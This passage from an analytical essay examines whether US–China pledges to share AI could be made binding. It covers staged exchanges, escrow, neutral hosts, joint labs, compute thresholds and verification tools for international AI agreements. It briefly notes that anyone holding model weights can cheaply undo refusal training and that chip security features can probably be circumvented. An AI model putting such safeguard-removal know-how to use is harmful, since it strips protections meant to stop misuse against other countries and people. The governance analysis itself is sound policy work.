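American officials have not given China's offer as a reason for the dialogue in any of their statements about it. Bessent spoke of shared risks and the danger of misunderstanding. The offer may still have influenced the United States, since the dialogue followed the founding of WAICO by about ten weeks. An American government that saw 29 countries join a Chinese organisation might well have wanted its own forum with Beijing.

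Other causes fit the timing at least as well. The Hugging Face break-in in July had made a channel for reporting incidents more obviously useful. Trump and Xi were also repairing relations generally, and their meetings in May and September had produced a plan for tariff cuts and an extension of their trade truce to January 2027. AI was one part of this wider improvement, much as the agreement on the Apollo–Soyuz flight was in 1972.

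China's small orders for H200 chips are also weak evidence of restraint. China is buying fewer than it is allowed to, but Bessent attributes this to its effort to build its own chip industry, which would let it compete without American permission.

The same caution applies to the evidence that sharing sped up the race. Bessent linked Chinese models to the need to stay ahead, but the United States had already restricted chip exports in 2022, more than two years before DeepSeek released R1. Officials who already wanted to win may just have found a new argument. The American open models of August 2025 might also have been released without DeepSeek's example, although the link is closer there because DeepSeek had drawn so many users to open weights.

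Free Chinese models could still slow American companies by taking their customers and leaving them less money for research. García Herrero thinks open weights can erode American companies' market share and prices, but she expects severe strain on Chinese companies too. Any slowdown on either side would come from lost revenue, which the armed forces could replace from their own budgets.

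## Could a pledge to share AI be made binding?

No court can make a state hand over its technology. A pledge to share AI can be binding only in the looser sense that the state would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. None of the offers since 2017 meets that standard. Researchers have proposed arrangements that might, though most aim to limit AI rather than share it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list as an open research question whether benefit sharing could help states move from holding each other back with threats of sabotage to an agreement they can verify.

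### Why AI is harder to share than a reactor

Russia can withhold fuel if a reactor customer breaks a promise, but an AI supplier has no similar leverage over a country that has copied a model's weights. If the supplier hosts the model instead, it can cut off access, which leaves the recipient vulnerable.

Access to models can also leak know-how. Fudan University describes a White House memorandum alleging that groups based mainly in China ran "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. If the allegation is true, cutting off access would not recover what those groups had already learned.

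Written methods are of little use without experienced engineers and chips. A serious exchange of know-how would have to include both, and chips are what the United States most wants to keep from China.

Shared AI know-how also goes out of date quickly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. On that assumption, a model that the United States handed over eight months after finishing it would be no better than what Chinese companies already had.

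The recipient's hardest problem is that the supplier may have kept back its best system. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the result. The longer that progress stays hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is for both to keep to a safe pace.

### Five designs

| Design | Who gives what | Who checks | What happens on breach |
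|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits in exchange for limits | Leading states give access, chips or money, and recipients follow safety rules | An international body that certifies countries | Members withhold the benefits and may restrict trade |
| Staged exchange | Two states hand over a little at a time | Each checks what it received before its next step | The other state stops |
| Neutral host | The leader deposits a model for others to use | The host, with inspectors from both sides | The host cuts off a user that breaks the rules, or keeps the model running if the leader tries to withdraw it |
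| Joint laboratory | Members contribute money, chips and staff, and share the results | Staff from each country, who work together | Members expel the offender, which keeps what its staff learned |
| International monopoly | Members give up their own most advanced work | Inspectors who look for secret projects | Members impose penalties or restart their own programmes |

The most developed of these ideas is to offer benefits in exchange for limits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) suggests that leading states could make AI resources, access or money depend on compliance with safety rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several related proposals. In one, which Robert Trager and others published in 2023, an international body would certify whole countries rather than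 companies. Members could refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries or to sell them specialised chips.

Trager's proposal resembles the bargain in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has the same limitation. It could influence a country that needs foreign AI, but China builds its own models, and the United States already restricts China's supply of chips. The proposal also covers only civilian AI. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones.

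A company's promise is easier to enforce than a state's because the company can be sued. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI firms commit early to donate profits that they could earn only through a transformative breakthrough. A firm gives up little by signing while such profits are unlikely, and it would already be bound if they arrived. But the clause would share money, which does not reassure a rival that fears military defeat.

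A neutral host could prevent the supplier from cutting off access. State A would deposit its model with a country or organisation that both sides trusted, and the host would run it for State B under agreed rules. However, the host would need chips and spare parts, most of which come from companies that the United States can regulate. B's armed forces would also be unlikely to ask the model anything important, because the host might show their questions to A. The service would soon be of little use unless A kept depositing new models.

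Joint laboratories usually take CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. CERN's members share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western AI companies, and calls a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable". Such a partnership might make China race harder, since it would combine the resources of China's competitors. A laboratory that included China would reassure each side only about the work done there, because each could keep a better programme at home, as NASA planned to do when Kennedy offered a joint Moon landing.

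### Monopolies modelled on 1946

An international monopoly would close this gap by banning the national programmes. Scholefield and colleagues describe two proposals that resemble the Atomic Development Authority of 1946. Under one, only a Multinational AGI Consortium could train models with more than 10²⁴ computing operations (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most mental tasks). Under the other, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models with more than 10²³ operations, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵.

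Many commercial models have already passed these limits. The European Union's AI law applies extra rules at 10²⁵ operations, ten times the consortium's threshold. The consortium would therefore have to take over work that companies in several countries already do. The Atomic Development Authority would have had an easier start, because in 1946 a single government owned the plants the Authority needed.

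The planners of 1946 relied on uranium being scarce, and today's proposals rely on advanced chips, which only a few companies can make and inspectors can count. But better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given model needs. If the requirement halved every year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²³ after three years to have the same effect. One proposal would have members meet at least once a year to review the limit, while other researchers think it may need revising every couple of months. A treaty body that required unanimity would struggle to revise it that often.

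*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is closer to Stimson's proposal than to Baruch's in one respect. The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of its governing council, and it would support each country's own efforts to check on the other. However, it would stop work towards superintelligence rather than share the results.

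The dispute over who goes first might be easier to settle now than it was in 1946, because both leading powers have advanced AI programmes and could halt them on the same day. But a halt would preserve the American lead, and China might want some technology in return for agreeing to halt.

### A staged exchange in three rounds

Suppose state A is seven months ahead of state B in AI and wants B to limit its largest training runs. They agree to exchange A's know-how for B's restraint in three rounds.

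| Round | A gives | B gives | What A has lost if B then stops | What B has lost if A then stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests for dangerous behaviour and reports of failed methods | Its own tests and reports | Almost nothing. Its lead is still seven months | Almost nothing |
| 2 | Notes on how it trained its previous model, which cut its lead to six months | A list of its large data centres, and entry for inspectors | One month of its lead, though it has a count of B's chips | The secrecy of its data centres, though it keeps the notes |
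| 3 | The methods behind its newest model, which cut its lead to three months | A limit on its largest training runs | Four months of its lead in total | The secrecy of its data centres and the progress it gave up under the limit, though it keeps the methods |

Neither side risks much in the first round. B may be more exposed than A in the second, because it cannot make its data centres secret again, though the count of its chips soon becomes inaccurate. If B's computing power doubled every six months, a year-old count would show only a quarter of it.

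A takes the greater risk in the third round because it cannot take back its newest methods, while B can lift the limit the next day. They could reduce this risk by splitting the round into three parts, with A handing over know-how worth one month of its lead for every three months that B keeps to the limit. If B stopped after the first part, A would have lost two months of its lead in total instead of four.

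Dividing the exchange into smaller steps still leaves a problem at the last one. Once B has the final instalment, it gains nothing more by keeping to the limit. A can foresee this and may refuse to deliver it. B can foresee that too, so it has a reason to stop complying one step earlier, and the same reasoning, applied to each earlier step, can prevent the exchange from starting. The speed of AI research helps, because A will have new methods to offer as long as it stays ahead. B then has to keep to the limit to get the next delivery, much as in the bargain that Stafford and Trager modelled. The arrangement would weaken as B caught up, since A would have less to offer.

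A deposit could give B another reason to keep its word. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss placing assets in escrow, where a third party holds them and the owner forfeits them if it breaks a commitment. They mainly consider an American promise not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival, but B could make a similar deposit, and A could make one to back its promise to deliver.

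Suppose B could gain $60 billion by secretly breaking the limit, and inspectors had a 60% chance of catching it. To deter B, the deposit would have to exceed $100 billion, because a 60% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $60 billion. If the inspectors had a 90% chance, about $67 billion would be enough. States have little experience with such deposits. Patell and Guest also warn that a sum that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a state that expected AI to make it vastly richer and more powerful.

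### Checking that both sides comply

Inspectors would have to confirm that each state used its declared computing power as it claimed and had no large undeclared data centres, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, considers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, which are much harder to hide than a small laboratory. Some of the tools for these checks exist, but others are still proposals.

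| Tool | What it could show | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage and satellite images | Undeclared data centres | States already use both for other purposes |
| Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | States could start soon, but loyal staff may keep quiet or lie |
| Chip counts and visits to data centres | How much computing power a state has | Inspectors could do much of this now, but no agreement between rivals admits them |
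| Security features inside chips | What the chips have been doing | Some chips have them, but a determined state could probably get round them |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Whether a data centre ran only the work its owner declared | A proposal that still needs development and testing |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing power | Meters exist, but the methods for interpreting them need more research |

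Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually combine these tools so that each covers the others' weaknesses. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments need not wait for these tools. It proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies and read their internal messages and work logs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) agrees that physical access can often replace tools that don't yet exist.

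Letting inspectors read a laboratory's work logs would probably be the best way to find out whether a company was withholding its best model, but the inspectors would also learn how it trains its models. A would in effect hand over most of its know-how on the first day, before B had limited anything, so there would be no point in staging the exchange. Inspectors who only counted chips would learn much less, but they couldn't tell B whether A had kept something back.

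Outside evaluators are a less intrusive option. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These are voluntary promises by companies, and the evaluators would not be working for a rival state. Scholefield and colleagues also quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

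Detecting a violation doesn't stop it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes tracking chips and auditing data centres, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It notes that the agency found discrepancies in North Korea's nuclear declarations in the 1990s. North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions.

The other side therefore needs enough time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement in which two countries pause their most advanced AI work but keep acquiring chips. In his example, the follower starts six months behind the leader. If the follower broke the agreement at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stayed paused. If it broke the agreement after two years, it would need less than six months, because it would have far more computing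 power. The leader would have to monitor it more and more closely, and after about 19 months the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to about 32 months.

Gan compares this with Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Five years would be much too long under the assumptions in his example, which are illustrative rather than forecasts. A limit on new chips would presumably help.

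Offering a rival technology in exchange for restraint may also make cheating harder to deter. In the model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Sharing know-how should have a similar effect, because it also helps the follower advance. The know-how that persuaded B to pause would leave A with less time to react if B cheated.

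### Objections to a binding pledge

Some of the commitments that would most reassure a rival may be technically impossible. For example, a state could promise that its AI would refuse to help attack another country. Patell and Guest point out that developers cannot yet make models refuse such requests reliably, and that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the refusal training. The rival would also need proof that no secret model existed. But Patell and Guest think that partial reassurance may be enough if the rival is unsure whether AI will give anyone a decisive advantage.

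Sharing may also arm hostile states. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that it could spread dangerous capabilities and suggest starting with digital infrastructure and applications for poorer countries. That would be safer, but it would do little to restrain a rival. Safety techniques are better suited to exchange between rivals. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that a method that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. Sharing the know-how that a rival really wants is unavoidably risky, and doing so in small instalments only limits how much the giver can lose at once.

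Governments may also be unable to share what private companies own. The US government buys AI from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI under contracts worth up to $200 million each, but buying their products does not entitle it to give away their training methods. The government would probably have to pay for those methods or pass a law to obtain them. The companies might accept some limits. The Center for American Progress quotes Anthropic as favouring a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", though it is easier to agree to slow down than to hand trade secrets to competitors.

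Neither government is well organised to carry out such a deal. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, both the United States and China lack an institution clearly in charge of evaluating advanced models, and the American evaluation process created in June 2026 is voluntary. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA, an American government-funded broadcaster, that even the planned channel for reporting AI incidents would first require each country to make its own companies report them.

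A later government could repudiate the deal. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem. A signal of what leaders want today may reveal little about what their successors will want, or what the same leaders will want once they have much more power. VOA reports that Trump already does not want to share America's lead with China. A treaty could require long notice before withdrawal, but a government that expected to win the race within that time might ignore the requirement.

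Neither side can bind its successors, but both can limit the harm a later withdrawal would do to the other. If a new president ended the exchange after the second round, B would keep the training notes and could close its data centres to inspectors again. B could not undo what the inspectors had already learned about those sites, so in an early round it should give up only what it could accept losing if the exchange ended after the next election.
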